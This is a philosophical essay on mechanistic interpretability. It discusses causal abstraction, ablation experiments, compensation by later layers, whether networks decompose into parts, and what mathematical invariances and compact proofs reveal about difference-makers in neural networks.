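### Mathematical formulas as hypotheses

Counting the 1s gives the right outputs for a mathematical reason. The answer for (0, 0, 0, 0) is 1, and changing any one bit changes whether its pair agrees, which reverses the answer. The answer is therefore 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. Because the positions of the 1s do not matter, a circuit that compared x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 would give the same answers.

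At least three procedures therefore fit all 16 inputs, and no further test on bits could tell them apart. The hidden units can, as two inputs show:

| | Input (0, 0, 0, 0) | Input (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Does x1 = x2? Does x3 = x4? | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Does x1 = x3? Does x2 = x4? | Yes, yes | No, no |
| Number of 1s | 0 | 2 |
| Activation of every hidden unit | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 |

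The hidden activations are identical on both inputs, so they cannot encode the number of 1s or whether x1 equals x3. A translation would have to assign two different values to the same activations, and *Causal Abstraction* notes that the relation between network and simple model does not hold in such a case. Observing the activations is enough here to reject two of the procedures. But observation alone could not confirm that the network uses the results of comparing x1 with x2 and x3 with x4, because u1 and u2 would show the same values even if they had no effect on the output.

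Millière and Buckner describe researchers' simple models as hypotheses about the computations a network carries out. On the causal view, a mathematical regularity remains a hypothesis about those computations even when someone has proved that it fits every output. The proof about even numbers gives an explanation by constraint of why the three procedures always agree, but it does not show which one the network carries out.

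The same concern with internal steps explains why Geiger and colleagues do not count recursive functions as computational models, although they accept Turing machines, Python programs and even pseudocode. Logicians build recursive functions from a few basic functions by fixed rules. Two equations, for example, define addition in terms of adding one:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Geiger and colleagues treat such definitions as a mathematical way to capture which functions are computable, and the definitions specify only which output belongs to which input. A causal model also needs variables that someone could set. In a Turing machine, these are the tape cells at each moment, and an intervention holds a cell fixed so that the machine cannot rewrite it. The equations for addition do not determine which numbers a machine stores while calculating 5 + 3. A program that applies the equations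 step by step does store intermediate numbers, so it would count as a computational model even though the function does not.

### Trained networks and wider inputs

Geiger and colleagues designed the bit network to match the circuit, but trained networks rarely match one so clearly. Geiger, Potts and Icard trained a network to implement the same kind of comparison and list its weights, but they report that inspecting the weights gave no insight into whether the network implemented it. They needed interventions to show that it did.

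A further difficulty is that trained networks tend to spread one piece of information over many units. *Causal Abstraction* gives a small example in which two units hold two bits, x1 and x2, in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees:

r1 = 0.94 × x1 + 0.34 × x2

r2 = −0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

To change x1 from 1 to 0 while x2 stays at 1, a researcher has to change both units, from about 1.28 and 0.60 to 0.34 and 0.94. She can do this by rotating the activations back, replacing the value of x1, and rotating them forward again. When Geiger and others trained a network to compare pairs of objects, they could not find separate sets of units that corresponded to P1 and P2. After rotating a hidden layer's activations, they found that the circuit did describe the network. This is good evidence that the theory applies to networks nobody designed by hand. It also raises the question of which translations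 to allow, since without limits almost any network would count as carrying out any procedure that gives the right outputs.

For large language models, Millière and Buckner expect only approximate causal abstraction, in which the simple model predicts the effects of most interventions correctly or nearly so. *Causal Abstraction* defines approximate abstraction relative to a similarity measure, a probability for each intervention and a cutoff, all of which the researcher must choose. A score of 90%, for example, could mean that the simple model fails on a few rare inputs, or that it leaves out a part of the network that matters on one input in ten.

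An exact match also depends on the range of inputs. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system whose two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. A simple model meets the formal condition on those inputs but predicts wrongly when the inputs are 1 and 0. The post argues that the simple model is unacceptable even if the inputs stay equal, because understanding an algorithm should help people predict what it does on other inputs. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict behaviour not yet observed, and they accept that their condition does not guarantee this.

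The bit network has the same limitation. Suppose the circuit compares whole numbers instead of bits. On (200, 0, 1, 0) both pairs differ, so the circuit's answer is 1. The differences are 200 and 1, so the network computes y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and its answer is 0. The network makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The circuit therefore describes the network exactly for bits, but not for whole numbers in general.

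## How network structure differs from a physical causal system

People who experiment on living cells or economies know little about how the parts interact and cannot set each part at will. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers who study neural networks have almost the opposite problem. They know the causal model "with complete certainty", can read every variable at once and can run long chains of interventions quickly, but most of the variables have no obvious meaning. Networks also differ from physical systems in ways that might cast doubt on whether experiments on activations reveal difference-makers.

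### Dependence by definition

In the toy network, h1 is 8 on the inputs 3 and 5 because h1 is defined as x1 + x2. A pendulum's period, by contrast, depends on its length through laws of nature that could have been different.

This does not undermine claims about difference-makers. Answering Woodward's what-if questions requires a relationship that still holds after someone changes one of its terms, and a definition is at least as stable as a law. For example, a shop's till adds 20% tax because of a rule, not a law of nature, but the price on the label still makes a difference to what the customer pays.

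Experiments on a network differ from physical experiments in how much they can teach. A physicist who times a pendulum might find that the accepted law is wrong, but a researcher who overwrites h2 with 9 and gets −1 has only done a subtraction. Her experiments become informative when the network is too large for her to predict the result, or when she is testing a simpler description of the network, such as the circuit that compares two pairs of bits.

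### Features and the activations that compose them

Philosophers usually require a cause to be distinct from its effect. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, and she would not have become one then if he had lived. But his death did not cause her widowhood, because being a widow consists in having a husband who has died. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this example to show that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation.

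Features and activations are related in a similar way. In the bit network, P1 is 1 when the activations u1 and u2 are equal and 0 otherwise. Changing u1 from 0 to 1 while u2 stays at 0 changes P1 from 1 to 0, but no further process leads from the activations to P1. Philosophers say that P1 *supervenes* on u1 and u2, meaning it cannot change unless at least one of them does. The activations therefore do not cause the feature.

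Whether the feature can cause the network's answer is harder to settle. Michael Baumgartner raised the problem for mental states. On Woodward's original conditions, an intervention on a variable may affect the outcome only through that variable. Nobody can change a person's thirst without changing her brain, and the brain state also affects her behaviour directly. No change to her thirst would then meet the condition, so thirst could not cause her to drink. The same applies to P1, because any patch that changes it also changes u1 or u2, and both affect the answer.

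Woodward replied by revising the conditions to exempt the states on which the variable of interest supervenes. Those states can't stay fixed while the variable changes, so it makes no sense to require holding them fixed. Baumgartner objected that no experiment could then distinguish a feature that affects the outcome from one that merely accompanies the states that do.

Baumgartner is right that no patch could show that P1 has an influence beyond that of u1 and u2. But interpretability researchers do not need it to have one. They claim that the answer depends on whether the two activations are equal, not on which is larger, and they can test this by setting the activations first to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1). If the answers differed, P1 would be the wrong description.

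Some features fail this kind of test. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of a kind that harms the heart and, on the usual simplified picture, a kind that protects it. Raising the total has no definite effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind goes up. The sum of the toy network's internal units behaves the same way. On the original input, h1 is 8 and h2 is 5, so the sum is 13 and the output is 3. Raising either unit by one makes the sum 14, but the output becomes 4 if h1 goes up and 2 if h2 goes up.

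A feature that is not distinct from its activations therefore can't be counted as a separate cause. It still counts as a difference-maker if every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on the output. P1 meets this condition when the activations are ones that bits can produce, but not in general, as the ablation that set both units to 0.25 showed.

### The order of computation and the chip

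A network's equations fix an order, because a calculation that uses h1 and h2 must come after they have been computed. The chip has to follow that order, but the equations don't otherwise determine how it does the calculations. It may calculate many units at once, or split one layer into pieces, and then use the same circuits for the next layer. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, points out that computers usually simulate networks through matrix operations. Only rare hardware, such as some chips modelled on the brain, has a separate physical part for each unit.

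Software that optimises programs can remove a unit. For whole numbers, it could replace the toy network's three equations with y = x1 and never calculate h2. The output would always be correct, but the machine would hold no value of h2 to overwrite. The claim that h2 makes a difference is therefore true of a run that calculates h2 but does not apply to the optimised run. Researchers avoid the problem by running a version of the network that stores the activations they want to change.

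The order in which the chip does the operations can also affect the last digits of a result. In the standard format many programs use for decimals, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Such differences rarely matter, but they show that a machine only approximates the network's equations.

Rabiza accepts that networks may not meet a strict philosophical standard for mechanisms, which requires an explanation to describe every causally relevant part and operation. Because a network's specification leaves out the physical machine, he calls explanations of networks "mechanism sketches", a term from Piccinini and Craver for explanations that omit some structural details. He thinks a sketch is normally enough, except where the hardware can cause failures, as when a self-driving car's processor is too slow to recognise images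 in time.

The differences between a network and the chip that runs it undermine claims about where or when something happens in the machine, but not claims about which values, if changed, would have changed the output, as long as the machine calculates those values.

### States that no input produces

Experiments on networks in one respect give better evidence about difference-makers than most experiments on physical systems, because a researcher can repeat them from exactly the same state. The researcher can run a network on the same prompt a thousand times, change a single number in each run, and attribute any difference in the output to that number. A biologist who silences a different cell in each trial cannot first return the animal's brain to exactly the same state.

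The same control lets researchers create states that never occur in ordinary use. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how far common ablations depart from ordinary use. They asked four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for just over half of the model's ability to tell the two apart.

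Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, and let m be the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. Overwriting the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

(v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. The following invented numbers show what ablation does to two pairs, if the neuron's average over all the statements is 4:

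| Activations on the statement and its partner | Midpoint | Dose from setting the neuron to 0 | Dose from setting it to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 and 5 | 5.5 | −11 | −3 |

In both rows, setting the neuron to zero pushes the signal past the opposite value rather than removing it. The second pair gets a much larger dose only because its two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found that other parts of the models responded roughly in proportion to the dose between 1 and −1, but the response levelled off beyond −1. An extreme ablation can therefore mislead researchers about how the network behaves within its normal range.

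Ablation can put a network in an unusual state, a problem shared by physical experiments such as removing an animal's kidney. The result still shows what the network does after the change, but it applies to ordinary behaviour only if a real input could have put the network in a similar state.

### A choice of axes

The toy network's internal state is a pair of numbers, h1 and h2. The sum s = h1 + h2 and the gap d = h1 − h2 describe the same state just as well, since h1 and h2 can be calculated from them. On the original input, h1 is 8 and h2 is 5, so s is 13 and d is 3. The output equation is y = d, so only the gap makes a difference when the state is described by s and d, whereas both units make a difference when it is described by h1 and h2.

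The two descriptions are equivalent in every possible state, but they differ in which interventions change only one variable. Overwriting h2 with 9 changes one unit, but it changes both the sum (to 17) and the gap (to −1). This also explains why the sum had no definite effect earlier. Raising the sum by one lowers the output by one if h1 stays fixed, raises the output by one if h2 stays fixed, and leaves the output unchanged if the gap stays fixed.

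Sometimes a network's structure gives a reason to prefer one description of it. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would change the calculation. But where the next step only multiplies and adds, one can rotate the axes and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output. Ahmad and colleagues write the output of a single layer both as a sum of contributions from its neurons and as a sum along directions calculated from its weights, and the two sums give the same vector.

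The number of features need not match the number of units. Rabiza describes work at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers could also choose fewer features for a coarser view.

Physicists can also choose which variables to use. They can describe two weights joined by a spring by the position of each weight, or by the position of the centre and the length of the spring. Having this choice doesn't imply that the weights have no causes or effects. It follows that a claim about a difference-maker in a network is incomplete unless we specify which other variables stay fixed. Whether experiments can ever favour one choice of variables over the others is a separate question.

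### When later layers compensate

Large language models process text in pieces called tokens. Their layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so a change in one layer can alter what many later layers do. The model converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

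McGrath and colleagues measured these later changes in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, let the later layers recalculate, and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct effect, even though it should have fallen by at least that much, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

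Later layers made up for part of the loss in two ways. Some attention layers contributed more, as layer 20 did after attention layer 18 was ablated. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Later MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Others had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout.

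Philosophers know this pattern from physical examples. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, while Billy stands ready to throw if she does not. Her rock broke the window, even though the window would have broken without her throw. Compensation therefore undermines the common inference that a part has no role because ablating it changes little, but it does not show that a network lacks difference-makers. It also makes it important to specify what is being explained, because a layer may make little difference to whether the model gives the right answer but a large difference to how it arrives at that answer.

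Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced some of the compensation to normalisation, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. In a simple version, the step divides each number in the total by the root mean square of all the numbers. If the total is (6, 8), the root mean square is about 7.07 and the first number becomes 0.85. Suppose an ablation removes a part that contributed (3, 4), half of the total. The root mean square of the remaining (3, 4) is about 3.54, so the first number is again 0.85 and the rescaled total is unchanged.

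In their work, apparent repair also comes from a later part that always opposes an earlier one. Suppose an early part P adds 10 to a score and a later part N, which responds to P, subtracts 7. The net effect is 3. Ablating P also stops N from subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10, and an observer might mistake this for N repairing the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general: the connections that compensate are active all the time, and ablation only makes them visible. A single complete ablation cannot test this. Suppose P's contribution is halved from 10 to 5. If N always subtracts 70% of P's contribution, the net score is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. If N instead subtracts a constant 7 until P is completely gone, the net score is 5 − 7 = −2. Both versions of N give the same score when P is intact and when it is missing, so distinguishing them requires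 a partial ablation.

They therefore applied doses of 1, 0 and −1 to the core neurons and fitted a line to the contribution of each later neuron or direction. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the contribution rose as the core's signal weakened, and in the other 16 it fell. The lines also predicted the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which were not used in the fit, with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. Slopes tended to be larger when what the core neuron writes more closely matched what the later part reads, which one can calculate from the weights alone.

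This is good evidence for a standing connection, and it helps explain compensation. A neuron that opposes the core in the intact model is a difference-maker there too, even if researchers notice it because of an ablation. But the experiments cover one task and one position in the text, and the fit could not rule out other smooth curves. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response tested. That does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting an activation can shrink the running total, but replacing it with its partner's value need not.

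*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that compensation in the language model GPT-2 XL has three parts. When the researchers ablated ten attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer), the model recovered 0.97 logits of the lost margin. Larger contributions from the remaining components supplied 0.51 of this, and normalisation and weaker suppression of the answer supplied the rest. Compensation also appeared when the researchers left the heads running but stored the weights with less precision, so it is not only a side effect of deleting components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from an image model with random disturbances of the same size in the same place. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on how large the disturbance was.

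### Whether networks come apart

In mechanistic explanation, as philosophers of biology describe it, researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions, assign each function to a part of the system, and then show how the parts work together. This strategy fails if every part's role depends on what all the others are doing.

Stein's *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* argues that it does not. He starts from the view of several philosophers that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition and so have no mechanistic explanation. Neural networks appear to have such a structure. Either this appearance is wrong and networks can be decomposed, or interpretability research does not provide mechanistic explanations. Stein holds that empirical evidence counts against the first option and that case studies of central results in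 the field support the second. His conclusion concerns only one kind of explanation, so a result could fail to be mechanistic in his sense and still identify something that the output depends on.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, take the opposite view. They grant that functions may not correspond to single neurons or layers, but they allow a part to be a pattern spread over many neurons. They also regard decomposability as a matter of degree, so the only way to find out how far a particular network can be decomposed is to try.

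Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons seemed to detect curves. The researchers generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible and grouped the neurons by what they responded to. They then followed the connections back to the input and found that early layers detect simple edges, which later layers combine into lines and then curves. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters.

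Olah and colleagues also tested whether the neurons instead recognised particular curved objects. They ruled this out with artificial images, because the neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or whether the shapes were filled in. Finally, they set the weights of a blank network by hand according to their description, and its neurons responded to the same images in much the same way as the originals. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning that a false description would probably have failed it.

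Rabiza uses the same example and Anthropic's 4,000 features to argue that decomposition and localisation work for networks, even if philosophers doubt that networks are mechanisms in the full sense. Like Stein, he accepts that a strict definition of mechanism may exclude these explanations, but he thinks a sketch that identifies the working parts should still be called "mechanistic".

The curve circuit is strong evidence that some parts of some networks can be separated from the rest. The handmade network copied the structure of the original as well as its outputs, which makes it a better test than matching outputs alone. It shows that the described parts are enough to detect curves, but it doesn't show that they do so independently of everything else in InceptionV1. The curve circuit is also a small and visually intuitive part of one network, whereas Kästner and Crook want explanations of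 how whole systems work.

The evidence about compensation does not clearly favour either side. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for an ablated one, which complicates studying parts one at a time. They also found that ablating an attention layer usually left most later attention layers almost unchanged, and concluded that the layers are fairly loosely coupled.

### Predicting joint interventions

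A direct way to settle the dispute is to study the network's parts separately, use the results to predict what happens when several parts change together, and test those predictions. If the predictions hold, the network is decomposable in the sense that matters for explanation.

The combined effect of two patches does not have to equal the sum of their separate effects. In the bit network, patching either pair's units to indicate a difference changes the answer on (0, 0, 0, 0) from 1 to 0, but patching both pairs leaves it at 1. Adding the separate effects does not give this result, but the simple circuit predicts it because it specifies how the two comparisons combine.

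Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined joint effects in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads for this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by copying in their activations from prompts in which no name is repeated, and they measured the gap between the scores of the right name and the wrong one:

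| Heads ablated | Average fall in the gap |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, whereas adding the first two rows would predict a fall of 6.19. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

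The researchers also looked at pairs of heads. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has appeared twice, and others use this information to steer the model away from the repeated name. If the two groups form a chain, ablating a head in one group should make a head in the other matter less. This held for all 36 pairs. Results were less consistent for the heads known as backups, which should matter more when the main heads that copy the right name are removed. The effect of one backup rose from 0.05 to 0.31, two others gained smaller amounts, and a fourth went from hurting the model's performance to helping it. But three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect with or without the main heads.

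These results support Stein, because they show that knowing what each head does alone is not enough. The chain supports the mechanists, because the heads' roles correctly indicate how their effects combine. Neither result is the decisive test, because the roles did not come from studying the heads separately. Earlier researchers had worked them out partly by ablating groups of heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also warn that other models and tasks may not divide so neatly into groups with distinct functions.

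Some networks divide cleanly into parts. A program called Tracr compiles short pieces of code into networks with known parts. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between the part they changed and the rest of the network. Trained networks are harder to divide because their later layers do more than add up separate contributions.

For the 26 heads, a convincing test would measure the effects of ablating each head and each of the 325 pairs, then predict the effects of ablating larger, untested groups. If those predictions succeeded, Kästner and Crook would have the kind of decomposition they describe. If every new group needed its own measurement, the full set would take about 67 million measurements, and a list of what each head does would explain very little about how the heads work together.

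## What a mathematical regularity shows by itself

Testing every combination of a network's parts is usually impractical, so it matters how much researchers can learn about difference-makers from a mathematical regularity before they intervene. That depends on whether the regularity only fits the observed cases, follows from the network's architecture (the arrangement of its operations, whatever the weights), or follows from the weights of one trained network.

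### Prime numbers that track performance

Double descent and grokking are puzzling patterns in machine learning. In double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as researchers train larger versions of a network. In grokking, a network perfectly fits its training examples early on but does well on new ones only much later.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) offer a satirical theory to explain both patterns. They took an example of each, rounded the network's parameters (its weights and biases) to whole numbers, and counted the primes. Averaged over ten random starts, the count tracked performance on new data in both cases, although calculating it requires no test answers. As a mechanism, they suggest that training subtly favours prime weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the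 data.

The fit is due to the size of the parameters. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a parameter adds to the count only if it is at least about 1.5. In the grokking example, most parameters start close to zero and grow later in training, as accuracy on new data rises. In the double descent example, the larger networks also have more parameters to count.

The fit doesn't identify a difference-maker because it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the count. Raising a parameter from 1.49 to 1.51 adds a prime to the count but barely changes the network. Raising one from 2 to 3 may change the output a lot, even though the count stays the same.

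Jeffares and van der Schaar object mainly that the theory is useless outside the two examples. They call a training method that controls the number of prime parameters a dead end, which is a prediction about an intervention, but they report no test of it. They also doubt that parameter size would make a useful explanation. The evidence for size is better, though, because they cite work in which researchers produced grokking on other kinds of data by greatly increasing the parameters' starting size. It took that intervention to show that starting size was a difference-maker there.

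A regularity that only fits observations can still be valuable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the scaling laws of machine learning to Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to quantities that researchers choose, such as its size and the amount of training data. Training a model on twice as much data is an intervention on the amount of data, so a law that predicts the results of such runs is evidence about a difference-maker. The satirical experiments don't provide this kind of evidence, because nobody set the number of primes.

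### Shifting every score

Proved regularities can rule out difference-makers without any experiment. A language model's last step turns its scores z1, z2 and so on into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probability of answer i is

e^(zi) / (e^(z1) + e^(z2) + …).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^c, which cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 11, about 0.73 and 0.27. The overall level of the scores makes no difference to the probabilities in any network that ends in softmax, whatever its weights.

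The proof covers only equal shifts. Adding 1 to the first score alone gives (3, 1), and doubling both scores gives (4, 2). Either change raises the first probability to 0.88. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) includes theorems showing that a constant shift has no effect, while multiplying the scores makes the probabilities more or less concentrated. The proof also covers only the probabilities. A researcher who measures the effect of an ablation by one answer's raw score could record a fall of 10 when no probability has changed.

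Attention layers use softmax too. Each position in the text has a query vector and a key vector, and the score between two positions is the dot product of one's query and the other's key (multiply the matching entries and add the results). Softmax turns these scores into weights, which determine how much information comes from each position. Some models add the same vector, the key bias, to every key. For a query q, a key k and a bias b,

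q · (k + b) = q · k + q · b.

The last term is the same for every key, so the bias shifts all of a query's scores equally. If the query is (1, 2) and the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 1 and 2. Adding a bias of (3, 1) to each key makes the scores 6 and 7, but the attention weights stay at 0.27 and 0.73. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that the key bias is redundant and supports the result with experiments on several language tasks. A network can therefore contain many adjustable numbers that have no effect on its output.

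This proof also holds only for some forms of attention. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* gives a version of it for attention without normalisation. If a model rescales each key to a standard length after adding the bias, the bias can change some scores more than others. The same can happen if the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, which is a common way to encode word order.

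Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, separates what the algebra of attention guarantees from what happens to hold in practice. Subtracting the average from a query's scores makes them add up to zero in every model. In every language model Lee tested, the variation in these scores was also spread over many positions, not concentrated at a few, but the algebra does not require this.

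### Directions that later weights cancel

A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, and the matrix's *null space* consists of the vectors that it turns into zeros. If W is the matrix, a an activation vector and n a vector in the null space, then

W(a + n) = Wa.

When Wn = 0, adding n to the activation a does not change anything that depends only on Wa. In the cancelling toy network, for example, the output weights 1 and −1 cancel along the diagonal (1, 1), so adding (1, 1) to the activation does not change the output.

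The direction n is idle only if every later part of the network that uses the activation does so through a matrix that sends n to zero. Normalisation can break this condition in a language model. Suppose the running total is (1, 1) just before the final normalisation and matrix. The matrix uses the first number as the score of one answer and multiplies the second by zero, while another answer always scores 0. The root mean square of the total is 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged, and the first answer has a probability of 0.73. If a neuron then adds 6 to the second number, the total becomes (1, 7) and its root mean square is 5. Normalisation shrinks the first number to 0.2, and the first answer's probability falls to 0.55.

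Real models contain such neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies some in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly along directions to which the final matrix barely responds, yet significantly change the output through normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports the same neurons in versions of GPT-2 further trained to work without normalisation, where they cannot affect the output this way. Inspecting only the final matrix would therefore wrongly suggest that these neurons have little effect on the output in the original models.

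Some proofs of this kind hold only for certain data. Suppose x1 equals x2 in every input of a dataset. A unit that computes 2x1 + 3x2 then gives the same output as one that computes 3x1 + 2x2. On the new input (3, 9), the first unit gives 33 and the second gives 27. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which a change to the first layer's weights has no effect because it cancels on all the data.

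### Rescaling a unit

A ReLU unit allows another change without effect. One can multiply its input weights and bias by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. For example,

5 × ReLU(2x1 + 3x2) = 1.25 × ReLU(8x1 + 12x2).

On the input (1, 1), the unit's activation is 5 on the left and 20 on the right, but both sides equal 25. The size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to how much a unit matters unless one also looks at the output weights.

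The example also counts against the prime-number theory. The parameters on the left are 2, 3 and 5, all prime. Those on the right are 8, 12 and 1.25 (which rounds to 1), and none is prime. The number of primes falls from three to zero, but the output stays the same. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes more generally that a quantity that changes while the function stays the same is a property of the chosen parameters, not of what the network has learned.

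This argument also applies to parameter size, but only for the network in its current state. In ordinary training, the update to an input weight is proportional to the output weight that follows it, so the input weights on the right would at first get updates a quarter as large as those on the left. Parameter size can therefore affect what a network later learns, as the grokking experiments suggest, even though this rescaling does not change its current outputs.

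According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive factor α and dividing its output weight by α leaves its contribution unchanged if the activation function f satisfies f(αz) = αf(z) for every positive α. ReLU satisfies this condition, but tanh does not. Even with ReLU, the rescaling fails if the factor is negative. The weights still matter individually, since doubling the input weights without halving the output weight doubles the unit's contribution. Attention has a similar invariance. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that certain joint changes to queries and keys, such as doubling every query and halving every key, leave the attention weights the same.

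Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's outputs either. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites a proof that in some ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling are the only parameter changes that preserve the function. The outputs on all possible inputs therefore determine the weights of these networks up to reordering and rescaling, and the paper shows that it is often possible to recover them to that extent. Behaviour can therefore sometimes reveal internal structure. Other networks allow further parameter changes that preserve the function, so even a complete record of their outputs would not determine their weights up to reordering and rescaling.

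### Proofs of accuracy from the weights

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained 151 of them, from different random starts, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

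The weights show how the models do it. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores. Deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position left accuracy practically unchanged, so the order of the numbers hardly matters.

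Gross and colleagues then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input (50, 10, 20, 30), whose last number supplies the query. Suppose the model is right on every input that ends in 30, includes 50, and contains no numbers other than 50, 30 and 10. If it is also right on every such input with 20 in place of 10, then it must be right on (50, 10, 20, 30). The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the interpretation, such as the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

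| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for bounding sums more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are the same in every row, but the bounds get looser because the shorter proofs assume the worst about whatever they leave unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that gives the unexplained parts the most damaging values. A bound of 70% therefore shows that the explained parts are enough for 70% accuracy even in that worst case, but not that they are necessary, because a model might have a second way to reach the right answer.

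*Evaluating Explanations* recommends such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Both are needed because the tightest bound in the table comes from a proof that explains nothing. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same kind, models that matched the interpretation more closely tended to get tighter bounds. The relationship was moderate, and even where it was clearest, a straight-line fit explained only 41% of the variation.

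The main obstacle to proving bounds for larger models is that small errors accumulate. Suppose ten parts each contribute an error of 0.1, either up or down. If the directions are unknown, a proof must allow for a total error of 1, although random directions would typically give about 0.3. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

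### Beyond small models

Researchers have since tried to automate such proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) builds them from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. This avoids writing a new proof by hand for each model. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron. When the researchers penalised this during training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

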